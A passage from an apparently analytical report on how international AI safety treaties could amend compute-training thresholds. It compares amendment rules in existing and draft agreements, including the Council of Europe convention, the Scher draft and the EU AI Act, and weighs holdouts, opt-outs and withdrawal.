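All these estimates describe a world without a treaty. A cap on training would stop developers from building new, larger models for small ones to learn from, though they could still use the existing ones. Some algorithms also help more at larger scale, so a cap would reduce the benefit of finding them. In an experiment Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale, while a smaller change to the transformer saved no training compute. Better training data may depend less on scale, so a cap might slow that source of progress less.

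A treaty could also restrict the research itself, which Scher and colleagues think is necessary because efficiency gains would eventually make dangerous training possible on computers too small to monitor. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take two years to perform 10^24 operations but only about a week to perform 10^22. If *g* is 6, a task that once needed 10^24 operations needs only 10^22 after about two and a half years. Repeatedly lowering the threshold can therefore work only for a limited time.

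If restrictions on research reduced *g* to 1.5, an amendment that took 18 months would need to lower the threshold by a factor of only 1.8. Effective research restrictions would thus make it less important to amend the threshold quickly. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, or roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate. A secret or accidental discovery of that size would require a quick response even if *g* had been low for years. Governments would also have to keep updating the list of restricted research.

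### Speed is mainly an argument against ratification

Most of the delay comes from waiting for ratification. A treaty can avoid that wait without binding states that object, as SOLAS does through tacit acceptance. An opt-out rule still needs an objection period, so it is slightly slower than a vote that takes effect at once. If *g* is 6 and states have 60 days to object, as they do for changes to aviation standards, the threshold needs to fall by a further factor of 1.3. This small extra reduction is worth accepting to leave each government free to refuse, as long as the others can tolerate a refusal.

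Negotiators could also reduce the need for amendments by setting the threshold well below the level they considered dangerous. A tenfold margin would last about two years if *g* were 3, fifteen months if it were 6 and nine months if it were 20. In the meantime, however, the treaty would restrict many harmless models.

Alternatively, the original treaty could include a schedule that lowers the threshold automatically. All parties would then have agreed to each reduction when they joined, but the schedule could be badly wrong. If it assumed *g* was 6, it would cut the threshold by a factor of 36 over two years. After those two years, the threshold would be about 11 times too high if *g* turned out to be 20, or 4 times too low if it turned out to be 3. Somebody would need the power to correct the schedule, possibly against the wishes of a state that benefited from the mistake.

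### When one holdout defeats the purpose

Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* sorts global public goods by how countries' efforts combine to produce them. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort, so even if one country does nothing, the others' emissions cuts still help. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest participant. In 1977 smallpox was still spreading naturally in Somalia, which put every other country at risk of importing it again.

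If a single AI system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, a ban on the most dangerous training also depends on the weakest participant. Suppose ten states can train models at a treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If nine accept an amendment lowering the limit to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP and one opts out, the largest lawful training run in the world is still 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues believe that one such system could cause human extinction, so they conclude that a halt must cover every country. Experts disagree about how likely this is. If the main danger is instead that more developers will lead to more cyberattacks or fraud, each state that accepts a limit reduces the harm somewhat, and one opt-out is no worse than one country failing to cut its emissions. Governments that disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about whether a holdout is tolerable.

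Even if a single AI system could be catastrophic, a treaty that covers only some states can delay its development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. That delay could be valuable if governments used it to persuade the remaining states to join or to make AI safer.

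The smallpox comparison also has limits. Somalia wanted to eliminate the disease, and mostly needed money and vaccinators. A state that rejects an AI limit may be one of the strongest participants, and it may expect to gain by continuing while its rivals stop. Aid would not remove that incentive. Those rivals might then resume training to avoid falling behind.

A state with no right to opt out may still be tempted to keep training above the limit, but doing so would break the treaty. Other states would then have a legal basis for demanding explanations, holding inspections or imposing whatever penalties the treaty allows. The legal duty could also help a government that wanted to comply but faced pressure at home to keep training.

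No amendment rule can bind a state that never joined the treaty or has already left it. For these states, Scher and colleagues propose chip export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt their AI projects. Such measures are separate from the power to outvote a member, and a treaty might need them whatever its amendment rule.

### Which obligations can tolerate gaps?

A treaty would probably contain many obligations, and a gap would do more damage to some than to others.

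| Obligation | What happens if one capable state opts out | Is an opt-out tolerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most dangerous training | The state can lawfully train the system that the others have banned | Not if one system could cause a catastrophe |
| Controls on sales of AI chips | The state can supply buyers that the others have cut off | Not if it makes or resells many chips |
| Reports on large training runs | The others know less about that state, but still receive the remaining reports | Usually |
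| Common standards for testing models | Results are harder to compare across countries | Yes |

States have good reasons to use different testing standards. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes to the wording of a test question can greatly alter a model's results, and that no existing set of tests can certify a model as safe. A majority that imposed one method on everyone might choose a poor one. If some states used other methods, governments could compare the results.

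The case for binding objecting states to reporting rules is less clear-cut. A missing report does little harm if governments only want to follow general trends in AI. But if they rely on reports to check that nobody is breaking the training ban, a state that opts out of reporting can hide a violation. Whether reporting can be optional therefore depends on how else the parties verify compliance.

Not every state's refusal matters, even for the most important obligations. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss devices built into AI chips that could prove how an owner has used the chips. They say most policy goals would require some assurance that all "relevant actors" worldwide were following the same rules. But they expect such a system to govern the most powerful models even if some people had small amounts of unmonitored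 computing power. A country with no large data centres, no chip industry and no plans to build either could reject a lower threshold without putting anyone in danger.

### If only a few states can train the most advanced models

Frontier AI development takes thousands of expensive chips, and very few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues write that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced chips used for AI, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. They consider the US and China the essential members of any agreement. If so few states matter, they may be able to decide by consensus, without outvoting any of them.

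If every capable state must accept an amendment, its chance of passing depends heavily on how many such states there are. Suppose each has a 90 percent chance of accepting, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 81 percent with two states but only 35 percent with ten. In practice their decisions would not be independent, since one government's acceptance could reassure or pressure the rest. But the chance of a veto still tends to grow with each additional state that has one.

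The group may also grow as efficiency improves. If a training run costs $100 million today and *g* is 6, a developer could match the result for about $2.8 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Many more governments and companies could afford that. Strict control of chips would slow the spread, but a treaty that initially needed consensus between two states might eventually need the agreement of twenty.

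Requiring consensus among capable states also lets any one of them block a change that the others consider urgent. If the US and China are the two states most likely to build a dangerous system, a rule that gives both a veto cannot restrain either without its consent. Supporters of the rule have to hope that each government will see the danger for itself, or will accept a limit if the other does too. Arms control between rivals has usually relied on this kind of bargain.

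States that cannot build advanced AI themselves still matter if they host large data centres or resell chips. The capable states could agree among themselves and then bind the others by majority vote, but this would give the most dangerous participants the most protection from being bound against their will, as the UN Security Council veto does.

### Would powerful states join?

A rule that lets a majority bind every party can protect a treaty against holdouts only if the potential holdouts join. Environmental treaties that included the US or Russia were less likely to have such a rule. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the Security Council, and other countries with great economic or military resources, to join an AI agreement only if it serves their security and economic interests.

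Negotiators may have to choose between a strict treaty without a major AI power and a looser one that includes it. Suppose a state would stay out of a treaty that let other parties outvote it, but would join one with an opt-out and then accept 70 percent of the amendments. The strict treaty would never bind that state, while the looser one would bind it to most amendments and give the other parties regular meetings with it, information and a chance to change its mind. If an obligation depends on every capable state taking part, the looser treaty would be better even though its amendment rule is formally weaker.

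The calculation changes if the state would have joined anyway. If only members of an AI treaty could buy advanced chips, for example, a government might accept the risk of losing a vote in order to join. But the US and China are the states least likely to need such a benefit. It would mainly attract countries that depend on others for chips, so a binding rule might cover everyone except the states whose participation mattered most.

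### Other ways to keep a treaty up to date

Regular review conferences could adjust the limits without giving a majority the power to bind anyone. If *g* is 6, a threshold can become 6 times too loose between annual reviews, and almost 8,000 times too loose between reviews held every five years. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues examined call for a review at least once a year, while other researchers suggest one "every couple of months". But states may not agree at a conference. If it works by consensus, one state can keep the old threshold in place for everyone, which is worse for the others than letting that state opt out.

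New protocols are more useful for adding subjects that the original treaty left out, such as safety tests for a new type of AI system. States that want to go further can do so without waiting for the rest. Because a protocol binds only the states that join it, it suits obligations that still work when some states stay out. It would not bind a state that refused to join and continued dangerous training.

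A treaty could also define prohibited systems by their capabilities. It might ban any system able to help a novice make a biological weapon, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Better algorithms would not weaken that definition, so governments would have less need to amend it. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capability, but say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer might not discover that it had broken the ban until the dangerous system existed.

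Tests during or after training would help, but their results can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues discuss researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly but be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. Two governments could therefore look at the same result and disagree about whether the treaty banned the model.

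The treaty could prohibit a dangerous capability in its main text and use a compute threshold in an annex to decide which training runs need approval. The prohibition could stay the same for decades while the threshold changed often. But somebody would still have to decide whether a particular model had the banned capability. If each state decided for itself, a holdout could declare its own model safe. If an international body decided by majority vote, a state could lose that vote and be bound by the result, even though nobody had amended the treaty.

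## What do existing and proposed AI agreements say about amendment?

As of late 2026, no treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system a state or company may train. The first binding treaty on AI, which governments are still ratifying, is about human rights, and an amendment to it takes effect only after every party accepts it. The draft agreements that would limit training let some states bind others to amendments, but they give that power to different bodies. Under one of them, the United States and China could rewrite the whole agreement for every other party.

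### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties agree to ensure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention has no compute threshold and does not ban any kind of training. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

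The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and enters into force three to four months after that. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. It also signed on behalf of its 27 countries, so the three member ratifications will probably have to come from outside the EU, for example from Iceland, Norway or the United Kingdom. Albania's signature on 15 June brought the total to 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Albania's signature but still no date of entry into force for the EU.

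Under Article 28 of the convention, the conference of the parties gives its opinion on a proposed amendment, and the Committee of Ministers, where the 46 member governments sit, decides whether to approve it. An approved amendment enters into force 30 days after all parties have accepted it. Canada and Japan have signed the convention but have no vote in the Committee of Ministers, so they cannot stop it from approving an amendment. If either ratifies, however, it could block an amendment for every party by not accepting it.

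Under the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, so a party can block one just because its parliament never finds time to approve it. This matters less for a treaty of general principles, which may need few changes, than it would for a treaty that sets a compute threshold. An unhappy party can also leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason.

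### Voluntary promises and talks

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to set up internal controls and hire outside auditors. No other government signed, so the accord is not a treaty and treaty law does not govern how it changes. A company that dislikes a later version can decline it.

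The United States and China have started to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. In September 2026 they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but either government could abandon that political statement without breaking a treaty.

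Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path from such talks to a binding agreement, without recommending it over other routes. It begins with a joint declaration and some information sharing. The second stage adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and the two governments negotiate limits on training only in the third. The incident channel resembles part of the second stage, so on this path the harder negotiations have yet to begin.

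### An agreement that two states can amend

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 has an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. To amend the main text, the council circulates a proposal to all parties, explaining the reasons for the change and its expected effects. The amendment takes effect once every council member agrees. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council can reject them.

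The other parties have no vote, no right to ratify and no period in which to object. The draft does not require any delay between circulating a proposal and bringing it into force. If the agreement had 150 parties, two of them could bind the other 148. This gives those two more power than the United Nations Charter gives the five permanent members of the Security Council, who can block an amendment but need at least 124 other states to pass one.

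According to the commentary on the draft, revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but the article requires no support from anyone outside the council. The phrase may be left over from an earlier version of the draft, which required every party to accept changes to the main text. A government deciding whether to join should rely on the article.

The rule is mainly meant for speed, since two governments can agree faster than 150. It also reflects where the most advanced AI development takes place. Scher and colleagues add that requiring consensus in the council protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, because neither government could raise the threshold alone. But companies in these two countries would also gain most from a higher threshold. If both governments wanted to raise it, a more cautious state could not stop them, so the rule can override states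 that want stricter limits as well as states that want looser ones. The draft also does not require amendments to treat all parties alike.

Other states would have some influence. The council may invite some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they could not vote. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but it cannot change the text. The council could also admit new members, each with a veto. The draft leaves negotiators to decide who sits on the council. Council members pay the whole regular budget, so the other parties do not have to fund decisions they could not vote on.

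Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, complicates the question of coverage. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The commentary suggests a similar solution for AI. But a declaration about the original agreement would not necessarily cover later amendments. Unless it expressly did, Taiwan might need to make a new declaration for each important change.

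### Emergency changes

Compute thresholds can change more quickly than the main text. The agreement's staff, the Coalition Technical Body, may propose new thresholds, technical definitions and inspection methods, and either the United States or China may veto a proposal. The staff work under a Director-General whom the council appoints for four years.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research without waiting for the council's approval. The change takes effect at once but lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This differs from tacit acceptance, which counts a party's silence as acceptance of an amendment.

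The draft puts no limit on how far the Director-General may move a threshold. It also doesn't prevent the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31, which could make the temporary power last indefinitely. It is unclear whether the United States or China could cancel an emergency change before the 30 days are over. The commentary suggests they could, because it expects the staff's decisions to be subject to a veto by any council member. In that case, every other party would have to comply immediately with a change that either of the two could stop.

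### Unanimity for the text, a majority for the numbers

The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The draft acknowledges that its writers are not experts in international law. It would create an agency with a conference of all the parties and a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the council, and the conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms.

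No member of this council has a veto. If the council doesn't reach consensus within 24 hours on a new compute threshold proposed by the Director-General, a majority of the members present and voting can decide. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six could change the threshold for every party, even if the United States and China both voted no. The Director-General has the same 30-day emergency power as in the later version, but needs only a council majority to extend a change.

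Under the earlier version, a small country could win a council seat and help outvote a great power. The later version gives small countries no vote and ensures that the great powers cannot be outvoted. It would probably attract the United States and China more easily, but every other government would lose its say.

The main text of the earlier draft is much harder to change. Under *Article XIV* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and all parties must then accept it. A proposal that the council recommends counts as approved by all parties unless one of them rejects it within 90 days.

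This resembles the simplified procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an objection within 90 days sends a technical change to a conference that can outvote the objecting state. The AI draft also sets a deadline for rejecting a change, but it doesn't specify what happens after a rejection. A rejection might defeat the proposal, giving every state a veto. This reading fits best with the requirement that all parties accept amendments. A rejection might instead send the proposal to a vote, where the objecting state could argue its case, though the draft sets no majority for one. Or it might exempt only the state that rejected the change.

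The draft is also unclear about which changes need unanimity. A council majority may change "specific definitions and implementation methods", but a fundamental revision of an article's purpose requires an amendment. Lowering the threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP looks like a technical change, but lowering it to 10^18 FLOP, which a single Nvidia H100 chip can perform in about 17 minutes, would ban almost all AI training. An objecting state would call that a fundamental revision so that it could veto the change. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference settles such disputes, but the AI draft has no equivalent provision.

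Who can change the threshold could also depend on whether negotiators put it in the main text or in an annex. The writers expect many of the draft's details to end up in annexes or separate documents. The draft lets the conference of all parties revise annexes on the council's recommendation, but does not state what majority the conference needs. Moving the threshold to an annex might therefore require the conference to approve changes that a council majority could make alone if the threshold stayed in the main text.

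### Proposals that leave out the voting rule

Older proposals recognised that thresholds would have to fall but did not specify who could lower them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft that would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and require states to regulate those above 10^21. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, but the draft has no amendment clause and no voting rule for the review.

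Without such a rule, the Vienna Convention's defaults would probably apply. The parties could adopt a lower limit, but it would bind only the states that accepted it. Miotti also wanted an international agency to adjust the thresholds later, but the treaty would commit the parties only to negotiate in good faith to create one. If they did, the agency's founding treaty would have to set its voting rules. A state that refused to join could argue that the agency's decisions did not apply to it.

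Even a technical text needs a way to correct mistakes. Miotti's draft, for example, defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most large-scale training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the cap would leave out most of the computation it was meant to limit. Scher and colleagues instead count total operations in whatever format a developer uses, or the 16-bit equivalent if that is higher. Under the draft, a state that benefited from the narrower definition could refuse to accept the correction.

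The 2025 proposal by Scholefield and colleagues lists recommendations for a treaty. The treaty would allow training above a compute threshold but require audits, and states would have to pause any project whose risks national AI safety institutes found unacceptable. These institutes, which test advanced models for governments, would also set and revise the threshold, decide how to calculate it and possibly add other measures of risk.

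That gives the decision to people who understand the technology, but leaves open how they would resolve disagreements. If every institute had to agree, each would have a veto. If a majority could decide, foreign officials could change a state's obligations. If each institute decided for its own country, there would be no common threshold. China, described in the proposal as essential, had no official national institute when the proposal was published, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. China would therefore first have to decide who would represent it.

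Scholefield and colleagues also review proposals for a framework convention, a broad treaty that states add to through protocols. One proposal lists nine possible protocols. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend naming the planned protocols in the original treaty, with a timetable for negotiating them. A government would then know from the start which subjects the protocols would cover, and could still decide separately whether to join each one, including any that limited AI training.

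### How the European Union changes its threshold

Under the AI Act, EU institutions can already change a compute threshold without each government's consent. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may try to show that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

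Article 51 lets the Commission, the EU's executive, amend the threshold by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that the legislators gave it. The procedure in Article 97 works as follows:

1. The Commission consults experts from every member country and adopts the act.
2. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
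3. If neither objects, the new threshold applies in all 27 countries.

Silence counts as acceptance here too, but only the Parliament or the Council can block the new threshold by objecting. A government that dislikes it cannot opt out. To block it, the government has to persuade a majority of all members of the Parliament, or enough other governments to form a qualified majority in the Council, which depends on both the number of countries and their populations. It can also ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the act, for example on the ground that it changed an essential part of the law, which a delegated act may not do.

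The legislators gave the Commission this power for five years from August 2024. It renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke it earlier. None of the AI drafts has a comparable way for the parties to take back the power to change thresholds.

Scholefield and colleagues note similar delegations in two American measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order let the Secretary of Commerce revise a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a California bill would have given a state agency a similar task. President Trump revoked the order, and California's governor vetoed the bill.

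The EU's procedure would be hard to copy in a worldwide treaty. EU members have a directly elected parliament, a court that can fine them and decades of experience of being outvoted on ordinary laws. The stakes are also lower in the EU, because a model that crosses its threshold gets more supervision, while the strictest draft treaties would ban it.

### One objection under each text

Suppose a state is training a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. It uses 100 H100 chips at half their maximum speed, so the run takes about 117 days. It has no seat on either version of the council. On day 60, when the run has used about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, other states want to lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23, and the state objects.

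| Text | Who can lower the limit | What the objection achieves | What happens to the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The Director-General for 30 days, then the United States and China | Nothing, unless it persuades one of the two | It must stop |
| If Anyone Builds It | The Director-General for 30 days, then a majority of the council | Nothing, unless enough council members agree with it | It must stop |
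| Miotti | The parties, by an unspecified rule, or a future agency | Probably exempts the state, unless an agency has power over it | It can probably continue |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes, by an unspecified rule | Unclear | It can continue if it passes the audits |
| Council of Europe convention | All the parties, by adding a limit to the treaty | Blocks the amendment for everyone | It can continue |

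Under both of the stricter drafts, a party that finds a run above the limit must halt and report it. If the Director-General makes an emergency change on day 60, the state therefore has to stop its run about halfway through. Thirty days after the change, the old limit returns under the later draft if either the United States or China withholds approval, and under the earlier draft if the council vote is tied or lost. The state could also complain through the dispute procedure, but under both drafts the council that approved the change would judge the complaint.

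In the later version, the lower limit takes less away from this state than it seems to, because any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP already needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. The two governments could therefore stop the state's next model without an amendment. The earlier version protects the state more, because the agency's failure to respond within 30 days counts as approval. But the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, and the state can appeal only to the Director or the council.

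The closest EU comparison is a country that objects when the Commission lowers the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. The country would lose unless it found enough allies, but companies there could keep training if they met the additional requirements.

### What a state loses by leaving

In both stricter drafts, a party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A lower threshold can take effect immediately, so a state that gave notice the same day would still have to comply with it for a year.

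During that year it must also give up its ability to build dangerous AI. It has to hand over or disable every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. The state in the example would lose all 100 of its chips, including any it used only to run existing models. If it stayed and accepted the lower limit, it could keep the chips and use them for permitted work, so it would lose more by leaving than by complying.

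A state that left would still face what the drafts call Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. These are meant as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence. The parties would agree not to treat them as aggression or retaliate against them. Scher and colleagues want exit to be difficult because one state that left and resumed training could start a race. They cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. For negotiators who want stronger barriers, they suggest chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving their use.

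The duty to surrender chips applies while the state is still a party, so refusing would be a breach. The threat of force has a weaker legal basis. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and its obligations prevail over those in other treaties. The drafts rely on self-defence, but Article 51 of the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject a right to strike before an attack is imminent. A dangerous training run might not meet that test. A former party would also no longer be bound by its promise not to treat a strike as aggression.

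Miotti's proposal would make leaving much easier. A state would have to explain which extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It could then leave six months later and keep its chips. Easier exit makes membership a better sign of consent, but it also lets a state that rejects a lower limit resume training after those six months.

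## Under what conditions could an AI safety treaty bind objecting states and stay legitimate?

An AI safety treaty could bind an objecting state with some legitimacy if that state knew when it joined which limits a majority could change, and had a real chance of defeating the change. Seven conditions would help to meet this standard, though each has a drawback, usually delay, expense or a risk of deadlock. They do not fully solve the hardest problem, which is that advance consent means little unless a state can leave, but allowing states to leave may cause a treaty against catastrophic AI to fail.

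### A hypothetical treaty with 60 parties

Suppose 60 states have joined a treaty that bans AI training above 10^25 FLOP. Four of them each hold 22.5 percent of frontier compute, the chips that can train the most advanced models. The other 56 share the remaining 10 percent equally. Some parties propose lowering the limit to 10^24 FLOP. This has the support of 47 parties, while 13 oppose it, including one of the four large holders.

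The treaty is hypothetical, but the limits are realistic. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which specify a ban, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. The old limit would allow a training run of that size, but the new one would not.

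| Amendment rule | Does the change pass? | Parties under the new limit | Frontier compute under the new limit | Largest lawful training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: every party must accept | No | 0 | 0% | 10^25 FLOP |
| Opt-out: two thirds adopt, and objecting states are exempt | Yes, by 47 of 60 | 47 | 75% | 10^25 FLOP |
| Binding majority: two thirds decide for all | Yes, by 47 of 60 | 60 | 100% | 10^24 FLOP |
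| Double majority: two thirds overall, plus most of the four and most of the 56 | Yes, with 3 of the four and 44 of the 56 | 60 | 100% | 10^24 FLOP |

One state, with 22.5 percent of the world's frontier compute, accounts for almost all of the gap in coverage under the opt-out rule. The 12 smaller objectors hold only 2 percent between them. If the large objector held 50 percent, the opt-out rule would cover only 48 percent of compute, with the same 47 parties.

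Covering 75 percent of compute is a big improvement on the veto if each additional developer adds some risk, but it achieves much less if a single system could cause a catastrophe.

The two majority rules give the same result here, but would differ if a second large holder objected. The proposal would still have 46 of the 60 votes, more than two thirds, but only two of the four large holders would support it, so it would pass under the binding majority rule and fail under the double majority.

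### A closed list of changes

A state that accepts a general power of amendment can't know what obligations it may later face. Negotiators can narrow the power by listing the items that a majority may change and requiring ratification for everything else. In an AI treaty, the list might include the compute threshold, the size of chip cluster that owners must declare and the format of their reports. The treaty could also let a majority move the threshold only within a set range, such as 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar limits. Its quick amendment procedure covers the schedules of chemicals but not the rules on challenge inspections.

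A range also works as a time limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a range that spans a factor of 100 lasts about two and a half years. If it falls threefold each year, the range lasts a little over four. Governments then have to ask their parliaments for a new one. This renews the parliaments' consent, but it also lets a reluctant state hold out just when a lower limit is most needed.

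A list restricts the subject of a change but not the motive for it. Aarne and Petrie warn that a group of states could vote for a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. They discuss rules about future rules as a safeguard, but find it hard to define unfair treatment precisely enough for a computer chip to check. This is less of a problem for a treaty, because a tribunal can apply a general ban on discrimination. The tribunal should also decide whether the list covers a proposal, because the list offers little protection if the majority decides, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

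The best argument against a closed list is that it describes current technology. Scher and colleagues expect that their agreement would need updating if a new approach to AI required far fewer specialised chips. A majority could then lower the compute threshold as far as the list allowed and still fail to address the danger. Negotiators might accept this risk because a state can hardly consent to rules for a technology that nobody has described, but they would then rely on parliaments to act quickly in a crisis.

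### Votes for states without frontier AI

States without frontier AI could suffer from an accident that they did nothing to cause, which gives them a strong claim to a say in the limits. In the hypothetical treaty, a double majority adds nothing to their power. The change needs 40 votes overall, and at most four of those can come from the large holders, so at least 36 of the other 56 states, more than half, must already support it. Only the requirement for a majority of the four large holders can alter the result.

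When every state has one vote, this double majority protects the large holders. It would instead protect the 56 if the treaty weighted votes by compute or if a small council made the decisions. For example, the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the United States and China amend the agreement without the other parties' consent. If they also needed the support of most other parties, those parties could stop the two countries from raising the limit for their own companies.

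Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for the devices they propose putting in AI chips to enforce rules directly. A new rule would take effect only after every "approver" had signed it electronically. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs. Smaller states could jointly act as another approver, which would give them a reason to join. But each additional approver slows decisions, and the rules can only be as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept.

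They also considered letting a supermajority decide, but thought that major states would demand enough votes to block any rule they disliked. A government might give up that demand if it could not tell whether it would usually be in the majority or the minority, but the leading AI powers probably already have a fairly good idea of which they would be in.

The main objection to giving other states more votes is that deals or threats unrelated to AI may decide how those states vote. A government with little interest in AI could block a safety limit until it got a trade deal, or it could change sides under threat, as some governments appear to have done in the shipping talks. A secret ballot would make threats less effective, but it would prevent parliaments from checking how their own governments voted.

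### Published reasons from an independent panel

Japan could argue that the whaling commission's own scientists had not recommended the moratorium. An AI treaty could avoid this kind of complaint by requiring an independent panel to publish its findings before any binding vote. The Stockholm Convention has a committee of 31 experts that assesses a chemical's hazards before the parties decide whether to restrict it.

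Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, technical staff would test models trained within the limits and use the results to judge whether the limits should change. But the United States and China would appoint the head of this body and could dismiss that person. The staff would choose their own testing methods and would not have to publish the details. A state outvoted on a change to the limits would get its explanation from people who answer to the states that outvoted it.

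A panel also needs a question that experts can answer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers asking a council of experts how likely AI is to cause catastrophic harm over the next 25 years, with and without the treaty. Governments might reject the answer even if the experts were competent. Some might worry more about unemployment than about AI escaping human control, and some might be more or less cautious than the experts.

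A narrower question would be how much compute developers now need to match a given capability. Recent estimates of how much that requirement falls each year range from about twofold to two hundredfold, so an honest panel would have to publish a range. The treaty could then let the majority choose a limit within that range but not a stricter one.

A published report on which techniques save the most compute would help anyone trying to evade the limit. The panel might publish its conclusions and show the evidence only to experts chosen by each party. The public would then have to accept part of the argument without seeing the evidence for it.

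The requirement could also delay action too long when the danger is uncertain. Scher and colleagues want low limits because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If a majority had to prove the danger first, a lack of evidence would favour the state that wanted to continue training. The treaty should therefore require the majority to give reasons for a precaution, but not to prove that a catastrophe would otherwise happen.

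### Time for parliaments

Giving parliaments time to consider a change addresses the complaint that ministers make new obligations without their involvement. But each month of delay weakens the new limit.

Most of the notice should come before the vote, when a parliament can still influence its government's position. A treaty might require states to circulate a proposal 90 days before they vote on it, with the change taking effect 60 days after the vote. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold would have to fall by about half over those five months to keep up, and the proposal could allow for that. SOLAS already requires six months' circulation before adoption.

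Delegates would also need to keep to the text that parliaments had seen, whereas in 2024 delegates were still negotiating the health amendments at the assembly that adopted them. An AI treaty could let delegates weaken a proposed limit, but not tighten it.

Under a binding majority rule, a parliament that has notice of a proposed change can instruct its government how to vote, prepare the necessary laws or press for withdrawal, but it cannot veto the change. In the hypothetical treaty, the parliaments of the 13 objecting states would have had the chance to consider the change, but it would still bind those states.

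AI developers would also learn of the proposal and could use the five months to complete the largest training run the old limit allows. Finke has a similar worry about restrictions with a fixed end date, since developers who expect them to lapse can prepare in advance. The treaty could prohibit new runs above the proposed limit from the day of circulation, but that would impose the limit before anyone had voted for it.

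### Emergency changes that lapse unless confirmed

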